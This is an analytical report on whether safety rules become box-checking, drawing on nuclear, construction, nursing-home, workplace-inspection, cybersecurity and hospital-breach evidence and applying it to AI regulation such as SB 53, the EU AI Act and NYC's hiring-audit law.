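Another sign that safety work has become paperwork is a series of tests that never changes a release decision. A serious test should sometimes lead a company to delay a model, restrict access or add a safeguard. A few releases without a change prove little, since the models may have been safe enough. But if a serious test has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a change each time, the chance of no change in 20 releases is about 12 per cent, which is low enough to justify a closer look. It also helps to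 check whether the company defined failure before it saw the results.

How a company handles test findings is more informative than how many tests it runs. If testers report a serious fault, the company should fix it or explain why it accepts the risk. An auditor could look at how many serious findings remain open and for how long. A long list of open findings can also mean that the testers are good at finding faults, so the auditor should look at how severe the findings are and whether the company shipped the model anyway. A company could also improve its record by reclassifying serious faults as minor ones instead of fixing them.

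Dates can show that a document didn't influence a decision. If a company approved a release on Monday and wrote the risk assessment the following Thursday, the assessment couldn't have affected the approval. The tests it describes might have, if the team ran them before Monday. So auditors would need the dates of the tests as well as the date of the assessment.

Frimpong adds signs that concern authority: unclear veto power, safety roles that are only advisory, and slow decisions during incidents. An investigator could ask who can stop a release, whether that person has ever done so, and how long the company took to act on the last serious warning.

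## What happened to safety in hazardous industries as rules piled up?

Nuclear plants, building sites and nursing homes had many rules long before AI developers did, so we can use them to test the theories about box-checking. The evidence that a mass of rules distracts people from safety comes from an accident inquiry, interviews and observation. The evidence that enforcing rules prevents injuries is much stronger, because it includes studies in which the government chose at random which workplaces to inspect.

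### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the regulator's "vast body of regulations" tended to focus the industry "narrowly on the meeting of regulations" instead of on safety as a whole. It added that some rules, combined with the way states set electricity prices, may have discouraged companies from proposing safety improvements.

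The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that a restructured regulator "prescribe strict standards", and didn't conclude that the industry needed fewer or looser rules. It also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards, because "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It wanted every nuclear company to have a separate safety group that reported to senior managers.

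The rules were extensive but had gaps. Companies applying for a licence had to analyse only accidents in which a single system failed, but at Three Mile Island two systems failed independently. Parts labelled "safety-related" had to meet strict requirements, but most of these didn't apply to other parts, even ones that could affect safety. The regulator also paid little attention to how companies trained their operators. A company could therefore have followed every rule and still been unprepared for this accident.

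Enforcement was weak too. Inspectors often made no independent checks, relied heavily on the industry's own records and rarely used their limited power to impose fines. Their manual was so long that many of them didn't understand exactly what they were supposed to do.

The inquiry looked closely at one accident but did not compare the plant with similar plants that had fewer rules. It also found so many faults that nobody can say how much the volume of regulation contributed. The accident could have resulted from too many rules, the wrong rules or too little enforcement.

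### Paperwork on building sites

Construction researchers have studied much more directly how safety procedures waste time. *Safety clutter*, published by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues in June 2026, classifies this waste based on focus groups and fieldwork. The three focus groups, each lasting a day, included 29 experienced safety professionals. For the fieldwork, one researcher spent about 200 hours on 11 North American building sites, following crews through whole shifts and asking 26 people about the safety tasks they were doing.

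The researchers define clutter as the wasteful part of a safety activity, so a useful meeting can contain clutter if the wrong people attend. They found 11 types, shown here with examples from the study.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Overcomplicated | An online hazard form takes 45 minutes, and many of its steps don't apply to the job |
| Overdone | A work permit needs four signatures, although only one department has relevant oversight |
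| Repetitive | A crew sits through three meetings and starts work three hours late |
| Misguided | A welder has to take training unrelated to welding |
| Misplaced | A crew discusses a job's hazards in a trailer, long before the job and away from it |
| Dead-end | Managers demand near-miss reports that nobody acts on |
| Unreachable | A weak internet connection locks workers out of the safety system |
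| Noisy | Dozens of minor checkboxes draw attention away from the serious risks |
| Buried | Lessons from past accidents sit in long files that are hard to search |
| Incorrect | A company uses its overall injury rate to judge its risk of deaths |
| Obsolete | New workers take a course on tasks the company no longer does |

Only the last two types are waste no matter how well a company carries them out. Raheemy and colleagues think a company could fix the other nine by redesigning the activity, for example by holding the meeting in the work area instead of the trailer.

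One worker spent more than an hour and a half every morning on four safety forms. A field leader complained that such paperwork "does not let me be onsite", where a supervisor could notice a missing guard rail.

None of this shows that clutter injures people, and Raheemy and colleagues say that a direct causal link to serious injuries still needs more evidence. They didn't test whether any activity on the sites improved safety. They relied on the judgement of the people doing the work, who could misjudge a precaution because they don't see the accidents it prevents. The sites weren't a representative sample, so the study can't show how common clutter is. The focus group experts belonged to the Construction Safety Research Alliance, which funded the work.

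Much of the clutter may have little to do with government. In *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including regulators and union representatives. One contractor was dealing with four or five outside auditors in a year, each with a different view of what its safety system should contain. Clients had sent the auditors, so a law that merged government forms wouldn't have helped. Another interviewee said that when nobody read their 60- or 90-page safety plans, companies kept the plans and added a short risk card.

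Lim and colleagues, whose funders include several construction firms and a safety regulator, warn that nobody has tested what happens after a company removes supposed clutter, and a form that looks pointless to a contractor may be protecting somebody.

### Nursing homes in two countries

In the late 1980s, Australia and the United States regulated nursing homes in almost opposite ways, so researchers could compare the two approaches. Australia introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, such as providing a homelike environment and respecting residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most American inspectors also had to check state rules, which brought the total to over a thousand.

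The American list of nursing home standards grew because almost everybody wanted precision. Nursing homes complained that vague standards led to unfair ratings, while consumer groups and lawyers thought vague standards were impossible to enforce. Lawmakers responded by splitting one standard into two, and later splitting each of those again. A reform in 1986 cut the federal list to 357 standards, but a law the next year added many more.

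*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found that inspections of nursing homes under the Australian standards were consistent, although the researchers had expected otherwise. In 50 homes, an independent rater worked alongside the official team without discussing the standards with them. The correlation between their overall compliance scores was 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. American studies that compared two teams in the same homes found much less agreement.

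| American study | Gap between the two visits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin project, 20 homes | About a month | Both teams cited 8 per cent of the faults that either found |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | One day | The second team cited 25 per cent of the rules the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | None | Both teams cited 58 per cent of the faults |

These percentages aren't comparable with the Australian 0.93. Suppose two teams check the same 500 standards and each cites ten faults, with four in common. They agree on 25 per cent of the faults that either team found (four of 16), but they give the same rating on 98 per cent of the standards (488 of 500). The American figures use the first measure, which gives lower figures. A home's condition could also have changed in the month between the Wisconsin visits.

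Evidence from within the United States strengthens the contrast. In the Wisconsin project, professionals rated homes on just 11 criteria, and their scores agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.78. Those scores were almost unrelated to the number of faults government inspectors cited. Differences between the two countries can't explain that result, though the project's raters weren't government inspectors.

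#### How inspectors coped with 500 standards

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also observed 103 inspections in the two countries and found that American inspectors couldn't keep hundreds of standards in mind. The inspectors used a few repeatedly and forgot others entirely. They often decided that something was wrong and then searched the list for a rule to cite. How hard they searched depended partly on how bad they thought the home was, so a longer list gave them more discretion, the opposite of what lawmakers had intended.

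In one home, the food problems looked so serious that the inspectors didn't have time to investigate them. They marked every dietary standard as met and arranged for a dietician to visit two weeks later. The dietician found that many weren't met. In Australia, by contrast, inspectors discussed the evidence for each of the 31 standards and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

#### Care plans and sleeping residents

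Detailed instructions for inspectors also made it easier for homes to comply on paper. One administrator told the researchers, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff could wheel sleeping residents into the room to raise the count.

Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, use the term ritualism for following the accepted procedure for reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal. Inspectors had ordered one American home to add goals to its residents' care plans, and the home chose goals that were easy to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". The same home had rats, and it had staff who had never learned how to resuscitate a resident.

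Inspectors thought a nursing home should probably close, but they took only weak action because a nursing home lawyer had recently given them a hard time over another case and they didn't want to repeat the experience. They had plenty of violations to cite, but their reluctance to defend the citations held them back, rather than the long rulebook.

#### What the broad standards missed

Inspectors' ratings can be consistent and still be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that Australian inspectors reliably found problems near the surface but consistently missed some deeper ones. American inspectors had to watch staff give out medicines, and they often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspections didn't catch such errors. On this point the detailed American procedure was better for safety, and the researchers recommend that Australia copy parts of the American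 approach.

The studies were small and measured how consistently inspectors rated homes, not whether fewer residents came to harm. The Australian government also helped fund the researchers' work. Paperwork did later become a problem in Australia. Sturmberg and Gainsford (2019), in *Harmful consequences of bureaucratic rigour*, criticised the country's aged-care homes for focusing overwhelmingly on documenting processes at the expense of residents' wellbeing.

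### Randomly assigned inspections

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident. Injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the inspection's effect.

Random inspections in California provided a way around this problem. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar, eligible businesses that the agency hadn't picked.

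Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, converted to percentages, are about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and 8 to 40 per cent for costs. The benefit is therefore uncertain in size but unlikely to be due to chance.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said the study used workers' compensation claims instead of companies' own injury logs because inspectors often tell companies to keep better records. A company's logs may therefore show more injuries after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, recorded injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal government fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

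The fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the study covered. The researchers found no significant effect on jobs, payroll, sales or business survival. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected businesses had failed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. But the confidence interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so the study can't rule out a sizeable drop in sales.

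#### A larger lottery

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which high-injury workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, covers 13,251 workplaces. Serious injuries fell by 3 per cent at the workplaces the lottery picked and by an estimated 4 per cent at those inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

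That estimate is probably too low, because inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years. They also calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting its inspections better, which would require no new rules.

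### Do penalties matter, or just visits?

The Californian study doesn't separate inspections that led to a fine from those that didn't. Reviews of the wider research try to, but they disagree about how certain the findings are.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) summarises a review, led by the institute's Emile Tompa, of research from 1990 to 2013. The review found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries if they lead to a citation or penalty, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. The possibility of an inspection was less effective.

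*Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a more cautious 2013 review by Cochrane, a network known for strict reviews of medical evidence, found that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term. It found the effect of fines uncertain and rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low. Workers in some of the studies doubted that inspections help, because visits are rare and a company can fix a fault just long enough to fool the inspector.

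In the newest review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) combined results from Europe and North America and found a 25 per cent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (confidence interval 3 to 43 per cent). Most of the studies in the review weren't randomised. The two lottery studies found effects in the same direction but much smaller, which suggests that the pooled figure may be too high.

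Tompa's review also found moderate evidence that new workplace safety laws don't reduce injuries, which bears on accumulation more directly than the inspection studies do. Tompa warns against concluding that new laws are unnecessary, since many of the laws reviewed made small additions to systems that already had strong rules, and some studies may have measured injuries too soon. But people who worry about accumulation are worried about just this kind of small addition.

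Workplace smoking bans were an exception, with strong evidence that they reduced exposure to smoke. Tompa suggests they worked because they were clear, tied directly to the outcome and easy to check.

Other reviews of new rules have reached mixed conclusions. *Systematic literature review on the effects of occupational safety and health*, a summary from the Canadian safety organisation WSPS, cites a later review of 45 studies, which concluded that legislation may reduce injuries. It also cites a review of construction research, which found that regulation alone did not reduce them.

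### How both findings can be true

The inspection studies held the rules constant. Every business in the Californian study had to follow the same state safety rules, and the groups differed in whether an inspector came, so the study can't show whether fewer rules would have led to more or fewer injuries. The research on clutter and nursing homes covers the number and form of rules, but it doesn't measure what happens to injuries when a government stops enforcing rules.

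A workplace can have many useless rules and still become safer after an inspection. Suppose a factory has 100 requirements, of which 20 protect workers and 80 only produce paperwork, and it meets 60 per cent of each kind. After an inspector fines it, it meets 75 per cent of each kind. It now meets 15 of the protective requirements instead of 12, so injuries fall, but it also meets 60 of the paperwork requirements instead of 48. A randomised study would correctly find that the inspection reduced injuries, even though four fifths of the rules were useless.

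Levine argues that the Californian results are also evidence about the rules, because if most rules were expensive and did little for safety, inspections would have cost businesses money without preventing many injuries. This is a fair argument against the claim that workplace safety rules are mostly waste. It is weaker as an argument against clutter, because the extra paperwork in the example might cost too little to show up in sales figures, especially with such a wide margin of error.

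Accumulated rules can also weaken enforcement. American nursing-home inspectors had too many standards to check, and nuclear inspectors had a manual they couldn't follow. If inspections and penalties are the main reason injuries fall, rules may do the most harm when they pile up and make inspections less effective. Cutting rules would then help only if inspectors used the time saved to inspect more thoroughly.

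### What would carry over to AI?

Standards could easily multiply for AI too. One method already splits the AI Act's high-risk requirements into 66 checks. Developers, like nursing homes, have good reasons to want precise checks, but precise checks are easier to game. If a regulator publishes the exact questions it will use to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a company can train the model to refuse those questions and little else. Keeping some of the tests secret would make this harder.

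Broad standards have limits too. California's SB 53 leaves the details open, as the Australian standards did, but those standards worked because a team of inspectors spent hours in each home and asked residents about their lives. SB 53 relies mainly on documents that companies write about themselves, and regulators can't interview people affected by a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

The nuclear industry separates "safety-related" parts from all others. Some AI laws similarly divide models by computing power, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold. The Kemeny Commission wanted regulators to rank nuclear parts by their importance to safety instead of sorting them into two groups. For AI, that would mean considering what a model can do as well as how much computation went into it.

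Raheemy and colleagues expect the features of clutter to transfer between settings more readily than its causes. An AI developer could have risk reports that nobody reads, but it would take separate research to find out whether those reports exist because of the law, the customers or the company itself.

The size of the inspection effect wouldn't carry over to AI. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, insurers record them, and an inspector can often see the hazard and tell the company how to fix it. Severe harm from AI is rare, and developers don't have a proven fix for every dangerous behaviour they find. There are also too few frontier developers for a study that compares hundreds of inspected companies with hundreds that weren't inspected.

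American frontier AI laws don't yet provide for much like a surprise visit from a safety inspector. The closest equivalent is the coming Illinois audit, but the developer pays for it, whereas a California factory doesn't choose or pay its inspector.

Levine's warning about injury logs applies to AI incident reports. If reports rise after a government starts fining companies for failing to report incidents, the models may be no more dangerous than before. A fall in reports could mean that models are safer or that companies are reporting fewer of their incidents.

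A government could still use a lottery to decide which businesses to inspect among the wider group that will have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules. For example, if an authority can inspect only some of the companies that sell recruitment software, it could choose them at random and later compare how fairly the inspected and uninspected companies' systems treat applicants. It would have to run its own tests, since the companies' records might improve only because an inspector had asked to see them.

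## What has overlapping regulation done to cybersecurity work?

Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI safety than building sites or nursing homes. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a rule can become outdated soon after it takes effect. Much of the regulated work is on software, and many of the duties involve writing security plans, answering examiners and reporting incidents. Companies also answer to many regulators, as the GAO showed in its July 2026 count of federal rules.

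Cybersecurity also has a public record of failures, which AI safety mostly lacks. American hospitals must disclose breaches of patient data, so researchers can check whether required security work prevents them. But the best-known complaints about wasted time come from banks and infrastructure companies, so the complaints and the breach data mostly describe different organisations.

### The claim about bank security teams

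Warren (2024), in *Testimony of Pat Warren*, told a House subcommittee that several large financial firms had reported that their cyber teams spend more than 70 per cent of their time on regulatory compliance. The same firms reported that their security chiefs spend 30 to 50 per cent of their time on it.

Warren worked for the Bank Policy Institute, which ran the survey and lobbies for the largest banks in the United States. The testimony doesn't include the number of banks that answered, the questions, or a definition of compliance work. The 70 per cent figure is for "several firms", not an average, and we don't know what the other firms reported. MeriTalk, a trade news site, dropped that qualifier and attributed it to cyber teams "in the finance sector".

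The *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024), which summarises public comments to the White House cyber office (ONCD), gives a similar figure. A council representing the financial sector told the office that many security chiefs spend 30 to "upwards of 50 percent" of their time on compliance. Both figures may come from the same banks, so the second may not independently confirm the first. A March 2025 hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives shows that a senior official of the Bank Policy Institute also co-chaired the council's policy committee.

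The Bank Policy Institute also surveyed its members at the end of 2023 and found that the average bank spends 13 per cent of its IT budget on demonstrating compliance. This doesn't contradict the 70 per cent figure, because security is only one part of IT. The 13 per cent is an average, so it's a better guide to a typical large bank.

Warren's less famous numbers are more useful for measuring overlap. Banks said that 25 per cent of examiners' requests for information were duplicative or similar in scope, and that they could reuse only 30 per cent of their examination documents. Suppose a team spends 70 per cent of its time on compliance, all of it answering examiners' requests, and every request takes equally long. Removing the overlapping requests would free 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5 per cent of the team's time. In a team of 20, that is the time of three and a half people, but three quarters of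 the compliance work would remain.

Warren also concedes that most cybersecurity requirements for banks are "not directly duplicative", because each regulator has slightly different powers. But the requirements cover the same activities, so the same specialists have to answer every regulator, as do the six testers in the invented AI company.

Several banks reported pausing or slowing new projects, including preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they resolved examiners' findings. This is the survey's most direct evidence that compliance displaces security work, but a finding may identify a real weakness, and a bank may be right to fix it first. Other banks kept their projects on schedule while staff worked exceptionally long hours. Warren says the strain led to burnout and resignations in many cases, so the harm to security may have come later, when experienced people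 left.

### What companies told the GAO

The GAO has held a series of panels to ask industry representatives about overlapping cybersecurity rules. The first two reports came out in July 2025 and March 2026.

| | July 2025 report | March 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | Two, in May 2025 | One, in September 2025 |
| Participants | 12 | 7 |
| From individual companies or utilities | Fiserv, Cummins | Google, the water utility AlexRenew |
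| "A few" means | 2 to 4 people | 1 or 2 people |
| "Several" means | 5 to 8 people | 3 or 4 people |
| "Most" means | 9 or more people | 5 or more people |

Most of the other participants came from trade associations. The GAO picked people at random, but only from organisations that had commented on a proposed incident-reporting rule or on a federal request for views on harmonising cybersecurity rules. A company that finds its rules manageable has less reason to comment.

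In the first report, a few participants told the GAO that their staff spend upwards of half their time on cybersecurity compliance. A few said some organisations spend tens of millions of dollars on it, and that companies often reassign people hired to find threats. One said up to seven auditors could ask an organisation for the same information. One participant cited 13 cybersecurity regulations, while another cited only one.

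Several participants in the second report similarly told the GAO that reporting to multiple agencies limits the time they can spend responding to incidents or strengthening their systems. One described it as a choice between focusing on compliance and securing their infrastructure.

The timing of the work may matter more than the number of hours. Participants in the May panels described senior leaders and key staff dividing their time between stopping an attack and reporting it. One person in the September panel said that their sector must already notify its regulator within one hour, and that a proposed federal rule would require another report within 72 hours. If each report takes three hours, the yearly total is tiny, but those hours come when the company can least spare them. A measure of annual compliance hours would miss this. (The 72-hour rule was only a proposal at the time, so this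 part of the complaint was a forecast.)

Participants also named benefits. In May, a few said it had been difficult to get executives to invest in cybersecurity before federal rules existed. Staff who work on responsible AI have told researchers much the same about their own managers. A few participants also thought the rules had spread good practice between sectors and made security more comprehensive. In September, participants mostly named free guidance, assessments and scans as benefits, which government agencies can provide without a binding rule.

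Responses to the White House consultation were similarly mixed. Financial firms "broadly supported" stronger cybersecurity regulation but criticised the lack of alignment between regulators, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Lack of regulatory harmonization hurting cybersecurity outcomes* (2024). Many respondents said that complying with several sets of rules for the same risk had reduced their total spending on security programmes. Rules could easily raise security spending at companies that had neglected it while diverting money to compliance at companies that already took security seriously. Neither the consultation summary nor the panel reports include the spending data needed to check this.

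These are the perceptions of 19 people, most of whom represent organisations with an interest in lighter rules. The GAO warns that its summaries don't necessarily reflect the collective view of any sector. A third GAO report contains more complaints about conflicting and redundant rules from three infrastructure sectors (Geller 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*). More panels can show that a complaint is common, but not whether companies with more rules suffer more successful attacks.

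### Did required security work protect hospitals?

At the March 2025 hearing, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, acknowledged that regulations "risk being box-checking exercises" but said that a purely voluntary approach to cybersecurity had proved insufficient. Evidence from hospitals partly tests both claims.

#### Voluntary and required investment

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. They called an investment proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it came after one. They used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how different factors changed the rate of security failures over time.

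Organisations that invested proactively in security had fewer failures. Johnson reports in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* that proactive investment was also more cost-effective once the researchers included the cost of disclosing breaches. But external regulatory pressure weakened the benefit of proactive investment. Kwon and Johnson conclude that security measures do more good when organisations choose them than when they are required to adopt them.

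This is the most direct evidence that a legal duty can produce less security than a voluntary decision. Part of the difference may be because hospitals that invest voluntarily probably have better managers and better-trained staff. The model can adjust for an organisation's size or type more easily than for the quality of its management.

A law can also reduce breaches even if the investments it requires are less effective than voluntary ones. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 10 per cent annual chance of a breach. Without a law, 20 of them invest in security and cut their risk to 6 per cent, so we would expect (20 × 0.06) + (80 × 0.10) = 9.2 breaches. With a law, all 100 invest, but half-heartedly, so each cuts its risk only to 8 per cent. The expected number of breaches falls to 8, even though each required investment reduces risk by only half as much as a voluntary one.

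#### When compliance helped

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how compliance and security affect each other. Better compliance significantly improved security in hospitals with less mature security operations, but had no effect on security in hospitals where those operations were mature.

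Compliance work therefore had some value for the less mature hospitals. A hospital that has never listed who can open its patient records may find serious gaps when a rule makes it do so, while one that already reviews access every week would learn little from the exercise. The study relied on hospitals' perceived compliance, which may differ from what an inspector would find.

The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they formally attested that they met "meaningful use" standards, which included protecting patient data. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, and compared how their breaches changed.

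The results depended on the kind of breach. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. The researchers found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by insiders. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first, perhaps because staff were still learning the new systems or because hospitals had become better at noticing mistakes. They later fell, which a study that stopped after a few months would have missed.

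#### Real and symbolic adoption

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) tested whether box-checking explains why security spending often disappoints, using data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. It distinguishes substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, such as installing a security system that staff never learn to use.

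Angst and colleagues used a growth mixture model, which sorts hospitals into groups according to how their risk of a breach changes over time. Two groups fitted the data, which they identified as symbolic and substantive adopters. The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or faith-based, and to belong to smaller hospital groups. Security investments reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters, and the benefits took time to appear. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, using more security technology didn't directly reduce breaches.

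The finding fits the theory of symbolic compliance well, but nobody observed which hospitals were complying only symbolically. The model grouped hospitals partly by their breach records, and the researchers then used theory to interpret the groups. A small hospital with one overworked IT manager could produce the same pattern while trying its best. Breaches were also rare, at about two per 100 hospitals a year, which makes it harder to sort hospitals reliably.

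Angst and colleagues suggest that large hospital groups adopt practices more seriously partly because regulators and journalists watch them. They cite earlier research in which hospitals that faced active inspections were more likely to actually use quality programmes.

### When people stop complying

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposes that individual employees have a limited willingness, or "budget", to do extra work for security. It argues that each demand uses up some of this budget, and that once the total effort passes a limit, people start to ignore rules or work around them.

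Suppose an engineer at an AI company will put up with 30 minutes of security procedures a day, and three existing procedures take ten minutes each. If the company then adds a five-minute check before anyone copies model weights, the engineer may skip it, even though it is the quickest of the four and protects the company's most valuable asset. The engineer would have accepted the same check if it had been introduced first.

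Employees who have passed the limit stop following rules that work. This differs from the usual complaint about diverted time, where a security team may spend half its week on forms but still completes them.

The original evidence is 17 interviews with employees of two large companies. The interviewees described weighing the benefits and drawbacks of compliance for themselves and their employer. The drawbacks included effort, missed opportunities and embarrassment. The interviews support the idea that people make such trade-offs, but they don't establish where the limit lies or whether passing it leads to more breaches.

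The idea also concerns employees following company policies, not companies following laws. A company that runs out of capacity can hire somebody, but an employee can't. Small organisations may be closer to the employee's position. Participants in both sets of GAO panels said small organisations usually have to follow the same rules as large ones but often lack the staff to do so.

### Is compliance time always lost to security?

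None of the hospital studies measures how many regulators each hospital answers to or how many hours its staff spend on forms, so they can't show whether the number of rules matters, and they neither confirm nor refute the banks' 70 per cent. But compliance appears to have improved security in the less mature hospitals, which undermines an assumption behind the way people use that figure, that an hour of compliance is an hour taken from security.

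Time-use surveys would be more informative if they separated kinds of compliance work. Fixing a weakness that an examiner found is security work, even if a bank records it as compliance. Writing a plan for responding to an attack may be security work or only compliance, depending on whether anyone uses the plan. Rewriting that plan in another regulator's format is almost entirely lost time.

They would also need to ask what a company does with the time it saves. If the team of 20 no longer had to answer duplicate requests, the bank could give the spare hours to security projects or cut three jobs. Most of those complaining assume the hours would go to security, but a company that invested in security only because of the rules might well cut the jobs instead.

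Frontier developers don't fit neatly into either group of hospitals. A large developer may have mature computer security, in which case it would probably learn little from another security questionnaire. Methods for testing whether a model is dangerous are much less settled, so a rule that makes a developer write down its tests and their limits could still reveal gaps.

The hours spent on compliance may also shrink. Pearl and Healey (2026) argue in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that AI tools can take over much of the work created by duplicative and burdensome rules. The bank survey and the first GAO panels may therefore overstate how much time the same duties take at the end of 2026, particularly for companies that build such tools. But if a model writes the risk assessment, engineers lose the chance to notice a missing test while writing it themselves.

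## How have AI developers responded to binding rules so far?

New York City has the longest record of how companies respond to a binding AI rule. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias each year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law applies to companies that use hiring software, not the developers that sell it, and it requires far less than a frontier developer has to do. Its record therefore shows what companies do when an AI rule is easy to avoid, but not how they behave under a heavy regulatory burden.

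### New York City's hiring law

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Gerchick (2025) later found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

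These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would be covered. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and outsiders can't check. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

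New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential ones. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department in charge.

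Wide discretion and weak enforcement explain the missing audits better than the compliance burden does, since an employer could decide that the law didn't apply to it and expect nobody to question the decision. The burden is an unlikely cause because one audit a year and a notice are little work for a large employer, and an overloaded company would be more likely to post its audit late than to declare itself exempt.

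Overlap with federal discrimination law may also have discouraged employers from posting audits. Under a rule of thumb in that law, a hiring method looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most-selected group's. The city's law allows tools that fall below this threshold but makes employers publish the rates, which a rejected applicant could then use in a federal case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below four fifths. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. For these employers, the legal risk of publishing the audit may have been a greater burden than conducting it, and an estimate of compliance hours would miss that risk.

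Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. We can't tell whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish the same rates for human recruiters.

### What frontier developers have published

Frontier developers have responded very differently, at least in their written commitments. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, before any law required them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best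 commitment on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they adapted the criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They rated written commitments rather than practice, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Vagueness matters more now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, because a regulator could enforce very little of a promise to pause development "as appropriate".

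*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their training data, computing power, models and users. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for six that didn't. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

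Part of that fall comes from changes to the index, which added new indicators and companies. But Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reveals how much computing power it used for training.

Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. But signing is voluntary, so the code may have attracted companies that were already more open. Both ratings came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could fine anyone under its general-purpose rules, so they are best used as a baseline for later changes.

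The public can see only part of what companies file in Europe. Signatories send their safety frameworks and every update to the AI Office, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, only summarizes the company's EU framework. It is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and this use of one document for both laws suggests that the second law added much less writing than the first.

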